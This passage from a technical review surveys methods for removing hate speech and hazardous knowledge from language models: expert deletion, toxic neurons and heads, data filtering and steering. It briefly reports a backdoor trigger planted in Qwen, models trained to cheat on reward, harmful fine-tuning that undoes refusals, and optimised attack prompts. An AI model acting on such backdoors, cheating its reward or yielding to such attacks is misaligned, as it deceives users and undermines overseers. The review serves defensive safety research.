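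A rate below the filtered model's means that GRAFT not only prevented the model from learning to cheat but also made it disobey an instruction. Ward and colleagues note that this may be undesirable. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods had low cheating rates and the comparison was unclear. Each method had only one training run. Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for absorption as weak, partly because the two adapters responded to cheating with similar strength.

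### Training after the part is gone

The main results of these experiments don't include a relearning test after the part is detached. The figures from Zhou and colleagues give a reason to expect little resistance to relearning. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the original Llama-2 gave the worst-rated answers to 23% of harmful requests. Even fine-tuning on harmless profiles slightly weakened its refusals. Security vectors are meant to leave the model about as safe as it was originally, so another ten harmful examples would probably have a similar effect once the adapter is off.

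A company that does all the fine-tuning itself can reattach the part each time it fine-tunes, but it loses that control if it publishes the model's parameters. Persona vectors and GRAFT may leave a model more resistant to relearning an unwanted behaviour, since both can reduce the behaviour below its starting level. A relearning experiment could test this if it also included the original model and one fine-tuned on filtered data.

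## Studies of networks not built to be modular

Most of the methods described so far require developers to prepare a removable part before or during training. If ordinary training already concentrated abusive language in a few components, developers could instead find those components in a finished model and switch them off. An ordinary mixture of experts is the obvious place to look because it already has separate parts, although its developers included them to save computation.

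### What ordinary experts specialise in

Early studies disagreed about what determines routing. *RouterInterp* (2026) recounts that the developers of Mixtral, an early open mixture of experts, compared which experts processed text from different sources. They found little systematic difference and concluded that routing follows syntax more closely than topic. Work on another early model, OpenMoE, linked routing to the identity of the token, regardless of topic. Later papers disagree about what the study of a third model, OLMoE, shows. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that experts specialise in certain subjects, while *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) cites it as evidence that they specialise in such things as prepositions and punctuation.

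Part of the difficulty is measurement. Common words dominate any sample of text, so a simple count of the tokens an expert receives is misleading. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) therefore compares each expert's tokens with the average for its layer. *RouterInterp* makes a similar correction for subjects:

routing preference = (subject's share of the expert's tokens) ÷ (subject's share of all tokens)

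Suppose that code makes up 10% of the text. If each expert specialised in one subject, a few experts would have a preference for code of perhaps 8, and most would be near 0. The measured preferences instead cluster near 1. This fits the paper's claim that each expert handles small, unrelated topics from many subjects.

Some experts partly specialise in a subject, but changing how much the model uses them has only a modest effect. *What Gets Activated* (2026) identified such experts and raised or lowered their router weights. On mathematics, Mixtral scored 82.1% with the weights raised and 78.1% with them lowered, a gap of 4 points. The gap was 5.5 points for a DeepSeek model and 1.2 for a Qwen model. One would expect larger gaps if the models relied on those experts for most of their mathematical ability.

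### Subjects have their own neurons, in mixed experts

In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues offered an explanation for the disagreement by looking inside the experts. Each expert contains several hundred neurons or more, and each neuron adds its own small contribution to the expert's output. The researchers scored a neuron's importance for a kind of text as

importance = √(sum over all tokens of (*p* × *a*)²) × ‖*w*‖

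where *p* is the router's weight for the expert, *a* is how strongly the neuron responds, and ‖*w*‖ is the length of the list of numbers it adds to the output.

They applied this to six models and nine kinds of text, including medical questions, code and Chinese web pages, and picked out the top 6.25% of neurons for each kind. They found that some neurons are specific to particular subjects. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Random choice would give about 6%.

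The neurons most important for a given kind of text are not in experts of their own. For each kind, 13% to 23% of the experts held more than their share of the neurons important for that kind alone, and together these experts held 66% to 83% of those neurons. But only 28% to 40% of the most important neurons were important for one kind alone, and the rest were also important for at least one other. Deleting the experts richest in medical neurons would therefore damage other subjects and still leave some medical neurons in place.

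The form of a text, as well as its subject, affects which neurons matter most. Multiple-choice questions and free text on the same material shared only 35% of their top neurons. If the same is true of hate speech, the neurons that matter for a string of slurs may differ from those that matter for a courteous essay against a minority. This is a guess, because none of the nine kinds of text studied was hateful.

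The neurons' roles also change during training. In OLMoE, the correlation between neurons' importance at the first and last pretraining checkpoints was only 0.34, although the ranking of whole experts changed little from one checkpoint to the next. Neurons' importance mostly stopped changing after fine-tuning on example answers. A developer looking for the neurons behind a behaviour would do better to search the finished model than an early checkpoint.

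### What happens when an expert is deleted

Even an expert that contributes a lot to an unwanted answer may be replaceable. When a developer deletes that expert, the next one in the router's ranking takes its place and the router rescales the weights, as in FlexOlmo.

Song and Zheng (2026), in *RAZOR*, work out the effect. If no replacement steps in, deleting an expert with weight *w* and output *f* changes the layer's combined output *c* by

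change = *w* ÷ (1 − *w*) × ‖*f* − *c*‖

An expert therefore matters most when its output is far from the combined output, which isn't the same as having a large output. In one of their examples, three equally weighted experts produce 8, 3 and 10, with an average of 7. Deleting the first moves the average by only 0.5, the smallest change of the three. If the third expert produces −10 instead, the outputs have the same magnitudes as before, but deleting the second expert now changes the average least.

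The change can be even smaller if another expert replaces the deleted one. Suppose that, in the first case, the developer deletes the expert that produces 10. Without a replacement, the average falls from 7 to 5.5. If a fourth expert that produces, say, 9 takes its place with equal weight, the average falls only to 6.7. Similarly, deleting an expert to remove an insult could have little effect if the next expert in the ranking has learned much the same abuse.

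Song and Zheng used this calculation to shrink models by deleting the experts that the others could best replace. They compared it with simpler rules, such as deleting the experts that the router uses least. They did not retrain the models after deleting experts. The scores are averages over nine demanding tests.

| Experts deleted | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 61.6 |
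| 25%, most replaceable | 44.5 | 62.1 |
| 50%, most replaceable | 40.1 | 58.7 |
| 50%, least used | 27.9 | 50.0 |

A quarter of the experts could be removed with almost no loss. This saves memory, but it also suggests that removing a behaviour this way would be hard, because the remaining experts can make up for much of what is taken out. To remove hate speech, a developer would need to find experts that the model cannot do without when writing abuse but can do without for everything else. Song and Zheng did not look for such experts.

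Test scores also don't show some side effects. With half its experts deleted by the best rule, the Qwen model reached the length limit on 25.8% of its answers to programming problems, up from 16.0%. Safe behaviour can also be localised, so deleting experts may weaken it even when test scores stay about the same.

Deleting several experts at once is harder to predict, because their effects don't just add up. In *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how much pairs of experts contribute to the same tokens. Their method, HOPE, multiplies the two experts' weighted contributions and averages the result over the tokens that use both. In GLM-4.5-Air, which has 128 experts in each layer, the pair scores were on average 33% as large as the scores for single experts. There are also many more pairs, since deleting 64 experts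 from a layer involves 64 single scores but 2,016 scores for pairs among those experts.

Considering pairs of experts improved the choice of which to delete. With half the experts deleted, HOPE beat REAP, a leading method that scores each expert separately, in every test on long programming tasks, by 2.8 points on average and 6.1 at most. Without the pair scores, HOPE deletes the same experts as REAP, so the gain comes from those scores.

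HOPE's pair scores use only the size of each contribution, so they cannot show when two experts' contributions oppose each other. Song and Zheng found that this happens often. When they selected experts with a version of their score that ignores replacements, the deleted contributions partly cancelled each other in all 46 layers of GLM-4.7-Flash they examined. A developer who tests toxic experts one at a time could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect of deleting them together.

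### EMO: experts that form groups

A small change to training can make experts specialise by subject without any labels. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) describes earlier work in which experts specialised in shallow features of syntax when the router handled each token separately, and in subjects when it sent a whole passage to the same expert. EMO is a less rigid version of the second approach. For each training document, the router averages its scores for the experts over all the tokens and selects a pool of experts. Each token then uses eight experts from that pool. This method requires only document boundaries, not the source label that DEMix needed for every document.

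Wang and colleagues trained EMO and an ordinary mixture of experts on the same trillion tokens. Both have 128 experts per layer, one of which is always on. The size of EMO's pool varied at random between documents so that the trained model would work with subsets of any size. To test this, they used a few example questions to pick the most relevant experts for each subject, then discarded the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, and on school mathematics problems.

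| Experts kept | MMLU, ordinary | MMLU, EMO | Mathematics, ordinary | Mathematics, EMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42.4 | 42.8 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| 25% | 30.8 | 41.4 | 2.4 | 11.7 |
| 12.5% | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 | 12.2 |
| 6.25% | 22.7 | 36.1 | 2.9 | 6.9 |

With a quarter of its experts, EMO lost about one point on MMLU. With an eighth, it lost about three, while the ordinary model's score fell to the level of random guessing. With all its experts on, EMO scored slightly lower than the ordinary model on four of five groups of tests.

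The two models also divide text among their experts differently. When the researchers grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, the ordinary model's groups included prepositions, proper names and forms of the verb "to be", while EMO's included health, US politics and film reviews. One of EMO's groups, with about 4% of the tokens, consisted of spam, adult content, gambling and other low-quality text. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off that group's experts in products for children.

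They did not test this, and their results don't show that it would work. They show that a few experts are enough for a subject, but removal also requires that the model perform badly on the subject without those experts. Even if an eighth of the experts is enough for mathematics, the other seven-eighths might still handle it fairly well. Researchers could check by deleting a subject's experts and testing the model on that subject. The attention layers and the expert that is always on would remain after the deletion, and both were trained on every document.

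Hate speech poses a further problem for EMO's method, which assumes that a document has one subject. A forum page can contain a discussion of car repairs with a few abusive replies, and the whole page would train the same pool of experts.

### Toxic neurons and attention heads

Other researchers have searched ordinary densely trained models for the components behind toxic text. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) treated every neuron outside the attention layers as a crude toxicity detector. They ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments through a model and recorded each neuron's strongest response to each comment. A neuron's score, called the AUROC, is the probability that it responds more strongly to a random toxic comment than to a random non-toxic one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

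Setting the highest-scoring neurons to zero worked only in small doses. In MPT-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, zeroing more than about 2,000 neurons made the model worse at predicting ordinary text and also made its output *more* toxic. The researchers therefore turned neurons down instead of off, multiplying the response of every neuron that scored above 0.5 by

factor = 1 − 2 × (AUROC − 0.5)

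A neuron with a score of 0.6 keeps 80% of its response, and one with a score of 0.9 keeps 20%. The table gives toxicity on a sample of RealToxicityPrompts, scored by a public classifier instead of Perspective. When zeroing neurons, the researchers used the number that worked best for each model.

| Model | Toxicity, unchanged | Neurons zeroed | Neurons turned down | Perplexity on Wikipedia, unchanged and turned down |
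|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 9.0 and 9.5 |
| MPT-7B | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 6.0 and 6.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 6.0 and 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 6.2 and 7.0 |

A control experiment supports the choice of neurons. Turning down random neurons in MPT-7B made it worse at predicting Wikipedia text but hardly changed its toxicity. The best intervention may vary between models. Zeroing neurons worked better than turning them down on Llama 2 and Mistral, which the researchers tentatively link to differences in the models' design.

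Unusually, Suau and colleagues measured both what the models wrote and how well they predicted toxic text. Both measures moved in the wanted direction. Perplexity rose by a median of 193 across several kinds of toxic comment, including threats and attacks on identity, but by less than 2 on Wikipedia. However, a rise of 193 may mean the models forgot too much, and the researchers had no filtered model to compare with.

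The method also depends on the comments used to find the neurons. It did little against some prompts that told the model to be unethical and foolish, probably because the toxic comments were not examples of either. It might miss politely worded hatred for the same reason. When Mistral was given toxic openings, its toxicity fell only from 0.74 to 0.49.

Attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, can specialise too. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) looked for heads in Mistral-7B whose output consists largely of directions that make particular words more likely. Some heads promoted the names of months, and others promoted nationalities. To find toxic heads, the researchers listed toxic words from the model's answers and ranked the heads by how much of their output those words could account for.

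The researchers then reversed the sign of the top heads' output. Reversing 32 heads, about 3% of the total, cut the number of toxic answers to 66% of its original level on RealToxicityPrompts and to 49% on a second set of prompts. Reversing 32 random heads gave 113% and 95%. Toxic words that the researchers had left off the list also became rarer.

Reversing a head pushes the model away from the words that head used to favour, much as steering does, whereas removing it only takes away its contribution. The result therefore shows that these heads influence toxic output, but not how toxic the model would be without them.

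### Cutting a behaviour out of a finished model

Two methods from 2026 go further and try to remove a behaviour that a developer has named. In *From Latents to Wires* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the developer describes the behaviour in words. A program finds the components that push the model towards it, sets their output to zero, and tests the model again. If the behaviour returns in another form, the program looks for the components responsible for that form. Finally, it switches back on any components that don't need to be off to remove the behaviour.

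The best evidence comes from a behaviour that the researchers trained into Qwen3.5-4B themselves. The model learned to say that two different pieces of text were the same whenever the prompt contained the phrase "harbor copper violin". In one version, the researchers restricted this training to eight neurons in a single layer. The program switched off nine components, then restored eight of them. The one left off was among the eight trained neurons. With only that neuron off, the false answers stopped and the model still passed all ten checks of general ability.

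In the other version, the researchers spread the same behaviour over 24 neurons in three layers. The program had to switch off 315 components, only seven of which were among those 24 neurons. The model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 79.5 before the removal to 64.5, even after the program restored 167 of the components. Toxicity is probably more like this case, since it seemed to be spread thinly even in Monet, which was designed to have small experts.

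Behaviours the model had learned in normal training fell between these extremes. When Jin and colleagues removed Qwen's habit of naming itself, the first deletions made it name its maker, Alibaba, instead. The program eventually had to keep 38 components switched off. The model then no longer named itself on any of the test questions, but only three of those were new to the program. The result also may not extend to hate speech, which can take far more forms than a model's name.

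Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, tried to remove knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks from three small models. They paired each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swapped the model's activations between the two, one component at a time. A component matters if inserting its activations from the harmless question makes the hazardous answer worse, or if inserting those from the hazardous question carries the ability over to the harmless one. In Qwen3-8B, the top 20% of components accounted for about 58% of the total effect, so the knowledge was concentrated in those components, but much of it was spread across the rest.

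They then edited a small share of the parameters in those components, avoiding changes that would harm other abilities. Qwen's accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, and it kept 95.8% of its general performance. Gradient ascent on the whole model reduced accuracy to 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of general performance. Choosing where to edit therefore considerably reduced the harm to other abilities. Some hazardous knowledge remained, since accuracy was still above the 25% expected from guessing.

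A successful edit doesn't prove that the knowledge was stored in the edited place. Das and Roy cite earlier research in which a model could also be made to forget some knowledge by editing parameters other than those that seemed to hold it. In their own relearning test, all methods started at about 40% accuracy, and their model recovered more slowly than the others. Its accuracy still rose substantially with further retraining, and they describe the recovery as delayed rather than prevented.

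## What happens when harmful text never reaches the model

Perfectly removing a hate speech module would leave a model like one trained without hate speech. Several groups have trained such models by discarding toxic text beforehand. Their results suggest an upper limit on what switching off a module is likely to achieve by itself.

### How toxic a filtered model is

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained four models, each with 1.4 billion parameters, on C4, a large sample of web pages. They trained one on all of C4 and the other three on versions that excluded documents with a Perspective toxicity score above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 respectively. These cut-offs are strict, because only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more.

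The table gives the share of openings for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, and each model's loss on unseen C4 documents, in nats per token.

| Cut-off | Documents kept | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings | No opening | Loss on toxic documents | Loss on least toxic documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 44% | 16% | 2.62 | 2.30 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 9% | 3.16 | 2.33 |
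| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 11% | 3.28 | 2.32 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 4% | 3.52 | 2.47 |

Filtering clearly worked, but a model trained without four fifths of the documents still wrote toxic text after 41% of toxic openings.

The experiment measured both loss and toxic output, so it gives an idea of how the two are related. The mildest filter raised the loss on toxic documents by 0.54 nats, but the toxicity rate after toxic openings fell only from 87% to 63%. Removing DEMix's Reddit expert raised the loss on Reddit comments by less, 0.33 nats. The two studies used different text, so the comparison is rough, but a rise of this size after switching off a module gives a developer little reason to expect the abuse to stop.

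A simple check on the output did better than the strictest data filter. The researchers had the unfiltered model write up to four continuations and kept the first that a separate classifier rated as clean, or the least toxic of the four if none passed. This cut the rates to 31% after toxic openings and 5% after non-toxic ones. Combining the check with the strictest filter cut them to 8% and 1%. However, the check only suppresses output.

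Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic. They also found that, after strong filtering, most of the texts that Perspective still scored above 0.75 were not toxic. Of the strictest model's texts that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". The true remaining toxicity is therefore probably lower than the table suggests.

Strict filtering made the model worse in general. With the cut-off at 0.05, it predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50% to 35%. The mildest filter hardly changed the loss on the least toxic documents, so most of this decline comes from discarding a large amount of text that isn't toxic by any usual standard.

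### Leaving out whole sources

DEMix's modules correspond to sources, not toxicity scores. The closest match to removing a module perfectly is an experiment in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023). The researchers grouped the 22 sources of the Pile, a public text collection, into nine kinds and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models, leaving out one kind at a time. The toxicity figures below run from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the average change on four tests of recognising toxic text.

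| Left out | Share of the text | Toxicity after toxic openings | Toxicity after non-toxic openings | Recognising toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 88.9 | 45.4 | 0.0 |
| Social sources | 1.2% | 85.4 | 47.2 | +0.1 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | 89.0 | 49.4 | −0.4 |
| Books | 6.9% | 87.4 | 43.5 | −1.3 |
| OpenWeb | 6.9% | 88.0 | 42.1 | −1.5 |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | 87.8 | 46.2 | −1.9 |

No source made much difference. On a combined score that also includes prompts about gender, race and religion, leaving out books reduced toxicity most, because books contain more profanity and sexual content than the other sources. Leaving out the social sources did not reduce the score. The researchers trained each model only once, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

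The Pile's creators had already rejected some sources as too toxic, so none of the nine kinds resembles a hateful forum. Still, the results suggest that switching off a module for an ordinary source would do little for users, even if the removal were complete. Sorting documents by toxicity, as Welbl and colleagues did, had a much larger effect. This difference supports Parnas's advice to draw a module's boundary around whatever the developer expects to change.

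### Recognising toxic text

Longpre and colleagues filtered C4 by Perspective toxicity score at five cut-offs, which kept between 98% and 61% of the documents. They trained a model on each filtered version and fine-tuned it to detect offensive or hateful text. Removing more toxic text made the models' writing less toxic but made them worse at detection. The best detector on every data set was a model trained on data from an inverse filter, which discarded the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores.

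The strictest filter also lowered the average question-answering score by 2.7 points, while the inverse filter raised it by 1.7. The researchers note that the loss may come simply from having less training text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tests this in very small models. Dropping the toxic sentences, 3.4% of the total, slightly harmed performance and significantly reduced bias. Dropping the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias less. In those models, the loss of ability therefore came from having less text, and the reduction in bias came from removing the toxic text.

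Detection also suffered only modestly in Welbl and colleagues' experiment. They trained a toxicity classifier on each model's internal numbers and measured its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The score fell from 0.78 to 0.73 under the strictest filter. But these classifiers learned from labelled examples, and a chatbot that has to notice an insult without such training might lose more.

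Longpre and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritise recognition of toxic text during pretraining and reduce toxic output afterwards. A switchable module like the one proposed for FlexOlmo could serve both aims, except in a public chatbot that has to recognise abuse itself.

### Dialects and minority groups

Filters also discard harmless text, and do so unevenly. Before filtering, Welbl and colleagues' model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering increased the loss more for sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, it most harmed the model's predictions of text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. African American English makes up 0.07% of C4's documents, and the unfiltered model already predicted tweets in it less well than tweets in white-aligned English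 (the researchers' term for the comparison dialect), with losses of 5.53 and 4.77. Filtering widened that gap.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern with methods applied to an already trained GPT-2. One of these, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations as it generates text. It multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before steering, perplexity on African American English was about three times that on white-aligned English. GeDi, another steering method, raised that ratio to almost 400 at its strongest setting.

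The researchers also asked people to compare the detoxified models' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect with those of the original GPT-2. All the methods reduced toxicity, but every detoxified model tended to change the subject when given a tweet in African American English.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Minority groups are also often targets of abuse, so their names are common in toxic comments, and a classifier can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of toxicity. Of their methods, fine-tuning on comments labelled non-toxic is the closest to data filtering. It uses the same labels, so it can train the model away from the dialect as well as the insults.

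Several filters have this effect. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters described in them. The filters reduced harmful content but left vulnerable groups more underrepresented in the data. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the banned-word list used for C4 disproportionately removes African American English.

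A removable module would inherit this bias if the same classifiers chose its training text. Gradient routing could make the bias worse. If the labelled examples included harmless tweets in African American English, the module might also absorb unlabelled ones.

Perplexity can hide much of the damage. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least ε, it cannot raise the loss per token by more than

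−ln(ε) ÷ *n*

where *n* is the length of the text in tokens. Suppose a filter rejects 99 of every 100 texts about female actors, so that ε is 0.01. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss rises by at most 4.6 ÷ 100, or 0.046 nats per token. The model would almost never write about these women, but its perplexity would barely change. A developer who switches off a module should therefore also count how often the model mentions different groups and read what it writes about them.

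### Refusing harmful requests

Filtering can also affect how a chatbot responds to a harmful request. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text for safety from 0 (safest) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. They then taught all the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Every model they compared then refused nearly all harmful requests. Differences appeared after further fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals.

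| Pretraining text | Harmful requests obeyed |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten versions of text rated 1 to 3 added | 33.6% |
| Refusals based on text rated 4 or 5 also added | 25.1% |
| Moral education also added | 20.0% |

The model trained only on the safest text did worst. Maini and colleagues suggest that it had never seen unsafe patterns and so could not learn how to respond to them. Keeping only the safest text also removed much other information, which might have made the model weaker in general, and the five-point difference may be partly due to chance. The much larger improvement in the last three rows is better evidence that text *about* harmful subjects is useful.

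The rewritten text keeps the facts but changes how a page presents them. In one example, a web page offering a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) rewrote 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's notoriously racist politics board. The rewritten pairs scored as less toxic than conversations the same model had written from scratch. But when *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* rewrote toxic sentences instead of dropping them, bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting model had added its own biases.

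Maini and colleagues obtained their best result, 8.4%, by keeping some harmful text and inserting a special warning marker throughout the unsafe passages. When the finished model writes, the program discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that marker. Adding the marker only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%. Marking the text is an alternative to modules that uses labelled harmful text without setting parameters aside for it. Like steering, it leaves the harmful material in the model.

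### When toxic training data helps

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) is the most direct challenge to removing toxic text from training data. Li, Chen and colleagues, a different group from the Branch-Train-Merge researchers, propose that a model trained on some toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes the toxicity easier to suppress.

A language model represents far more features (subjects, styles, grammatical roles) than it has dimensions in its internal lists of numbers. If each feature corresponds to a direction, some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature *i* as its greatest overlap with any other feature:

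entanglement of *i* = largest |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*| over all other features *j*

Each *v* is a direction of length 1, so the value is 0 for a direction at right angles to all the others and 1 for one that coincides with another. If the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medical vocabulary, pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units along the medical vocabulary direction. With an overlap of 0.3, it moves only 3 units.

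The researchers first tested the idea in a tiny transformer that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions. With so few dimensions, the average entanglement cannot be below 0.43. They made some features rare in the training data and then gradually added examples of them. As they did, the entanglement of the rare features fell sharply and approached that of the others, about 0.8.

Next, they trained models with 1 billion parameters, two for each data mixture. Every mixture contained the same amount of C4, plus an amount of 4chan that ranged from none to 25% of the mixture. To see how well each attention head represented toxicity, they trained a simple classifier on its output. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan than with none, but more heads reached very high accuracy. That matters for steering because a developer can adjust only those heads.

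The steering method shifts the output of 30 chosen heads away from toxicity as the model generates text. The table compares the models trained with and without 4chan data. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, which rises as steering damages the model.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
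| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the C4 model on both tests, with almost the same loss.

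Strong steering exaggerates the 4chan model's advantage, because it damaged that model much more than the C4 model. A fairer comparison is between the C4 model with strong steering and the 4chan model with medium steering, which have similar losses of 2.88 and 2.85. In that comparison, the 4chan model is much better on ToxiGen, at 8.2 against 19.8, and slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. The advantage is therefore clearest on ToxiGen, which includes implicit hate and on which many other methods do badly.

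Training on 4chan data helped other ways of reducing toxicity to different degrees. With DPO, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, the 4chan model scored 27.5 on ToxiGen, against 38.9 for the C4 model. After ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, the scores were almost the same, at 37.6 for the 4chan model and 39.3 for the C4 model. Steering benefited most at 10% 4chan data and less at higher proportions.

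The models trained with 4chan data saw more text in total, and the main comparison has no model trained on the same amount of extra harmless forum text, so some of the gain might come from training on more informal conversation. The C4 model is also an imperfect example of a filtered model, because C4 still contains some toxic pages. These models are very small by current standards, and the best share of toxic text could be different for a large one.

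### What this means for removable modules

A modular developer also collects toxic text and trains on it, so the finding counts only against deleting everything the model learned from it. Li and colleagues' method works on attention heads, which are shared parameters in most modular designs. In FlexOlmo, the attention layers stay frozen while a module trains, so they would never learn from the toxic text. With the module turned off, the developer would have something like the C4 model in the table, which is less toxic without steering but harder to steer.

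Designs that contain harmful text less completely may behave differently. DEMix's attention layers train on every domain, and GRAM's core learns from half of the special batches. After removal, such a model might keep a fairly distinct representation of toxicity. It would then resemble a filtered model less closely but might be easier to steer. No published experiment appears to have tested this. Researchers could test it by steering a GRAM model with its hate speech module on and then off, and comparing toxicity at equal loss.

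The choice also depends on who controls the model, because anyone with the parameters can turn off the steering, which leaves the more toxic of the two models. Li and colleagues also tried prompts optimised to break each model's defences. Without steering, these prompts succeeded 80% of the time on the C4 model and 82% on the 4chan model. Strong steering reduced the rates to 46% and 38.5%. With 200 prompts, the gap between these two lower rates could be due to chance.

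### Harmful material in the prompt

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep a model from learning about biological weapons. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that contained at least two terms from a specialist list. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtered models performed as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. However, a filtered model can still use information that a user gives it.

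The researchers then wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, a further treatment that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, prevented them from doing so. But no combination of defences worked when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

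A prompt for hate speech can be much shorter than one for information about a virus, because the user can type an insult and ask for more instead of having to find the right paper. With the strictest filter in Welbl and colleagues' experiment, the toxicity rate was 4% without a prompt and 41% with a toxic one. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic text, it similarly became less toxic without a prompt but could still be toxic when given one.

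### Hatred made from ordinary words

A model can also write hateful text without any hateful material in its prompt or training data. For example, it could learn every word of "Families like theirs should not be allowed to rent here" from housing advertisements and tenancy rules, and the pattern "should not be allowed to" from articles about dogs in restaurants. Combining them requires only general knowledge of grammar, housing and social groups, which no developer would want to remove.

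O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for dangerous science than for toxicity because dangerous science depends on precise knowledge. A technical fact appears in few documents, so a model that never trains on those documents has no easy way to work it out. Toxicity and willingness to obey harmful requests are tendencies that don't require such knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models from *Safety Pretraining*, the models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. A prompt containing several harmful examples could also overcome the filtered models' defences. The explanation fits the results but remains a hypothesis, because no experiment has compared the two kinds of filtering in the same model.

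More precise filters would not solve this problem. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, which loses less useful text for the same effect and works better as models grow. The method targets knowledge, and its classifier identifies tokens related to a subject. A similar classifier for hate speech could remove slurs and the vocabulary of extremist forums, but the sentence about renting contains no token that it could sensibly remove.

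## Adding parts after training, in experiments and in products

Neither filters nor removable modules can stop a model from building a hateful sentence out of ordinary words, so developers have to keep correcting their models after release. Gururangan and colleagues argued that modular design makes these corrections quick. The evidence for adding parts is much better than for removing them, but several later experiments found that adding a part can harm a model's old abilities, even if the original parameters stay frozen.

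### An hour of training for each new domain

To add a domain to a finished DEMix model, Gururangan and colleagues ran a sample of the new text through the model to find the expert that fitted it best. They copied that expert in every layer and trained the copy on the new text with all the other parameters frozen. The expert for Covid-19 research, for example, started as a copy of the medical expert. Each addition took at most an hour on eight graphics processors. The largest DEMix model had trained for about 48 hours on 128 processors, so adding eight domains took about 1% as much processor time.

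The new domains included tweets, restaurant reviews, computer code and commercial contracts. The table gives average perplexity before and after the researchers added all eight experts.

| Parameters per GPU | New domains, 8 experts | New domains, 16 experts | Original domains, 8 experts | Original domains, 16 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 21.4 | 16.0 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| 350 million | 18.3 | 14.0 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
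| 760 million | 17.4 | 13.5 | 13.9 | 13.7 |
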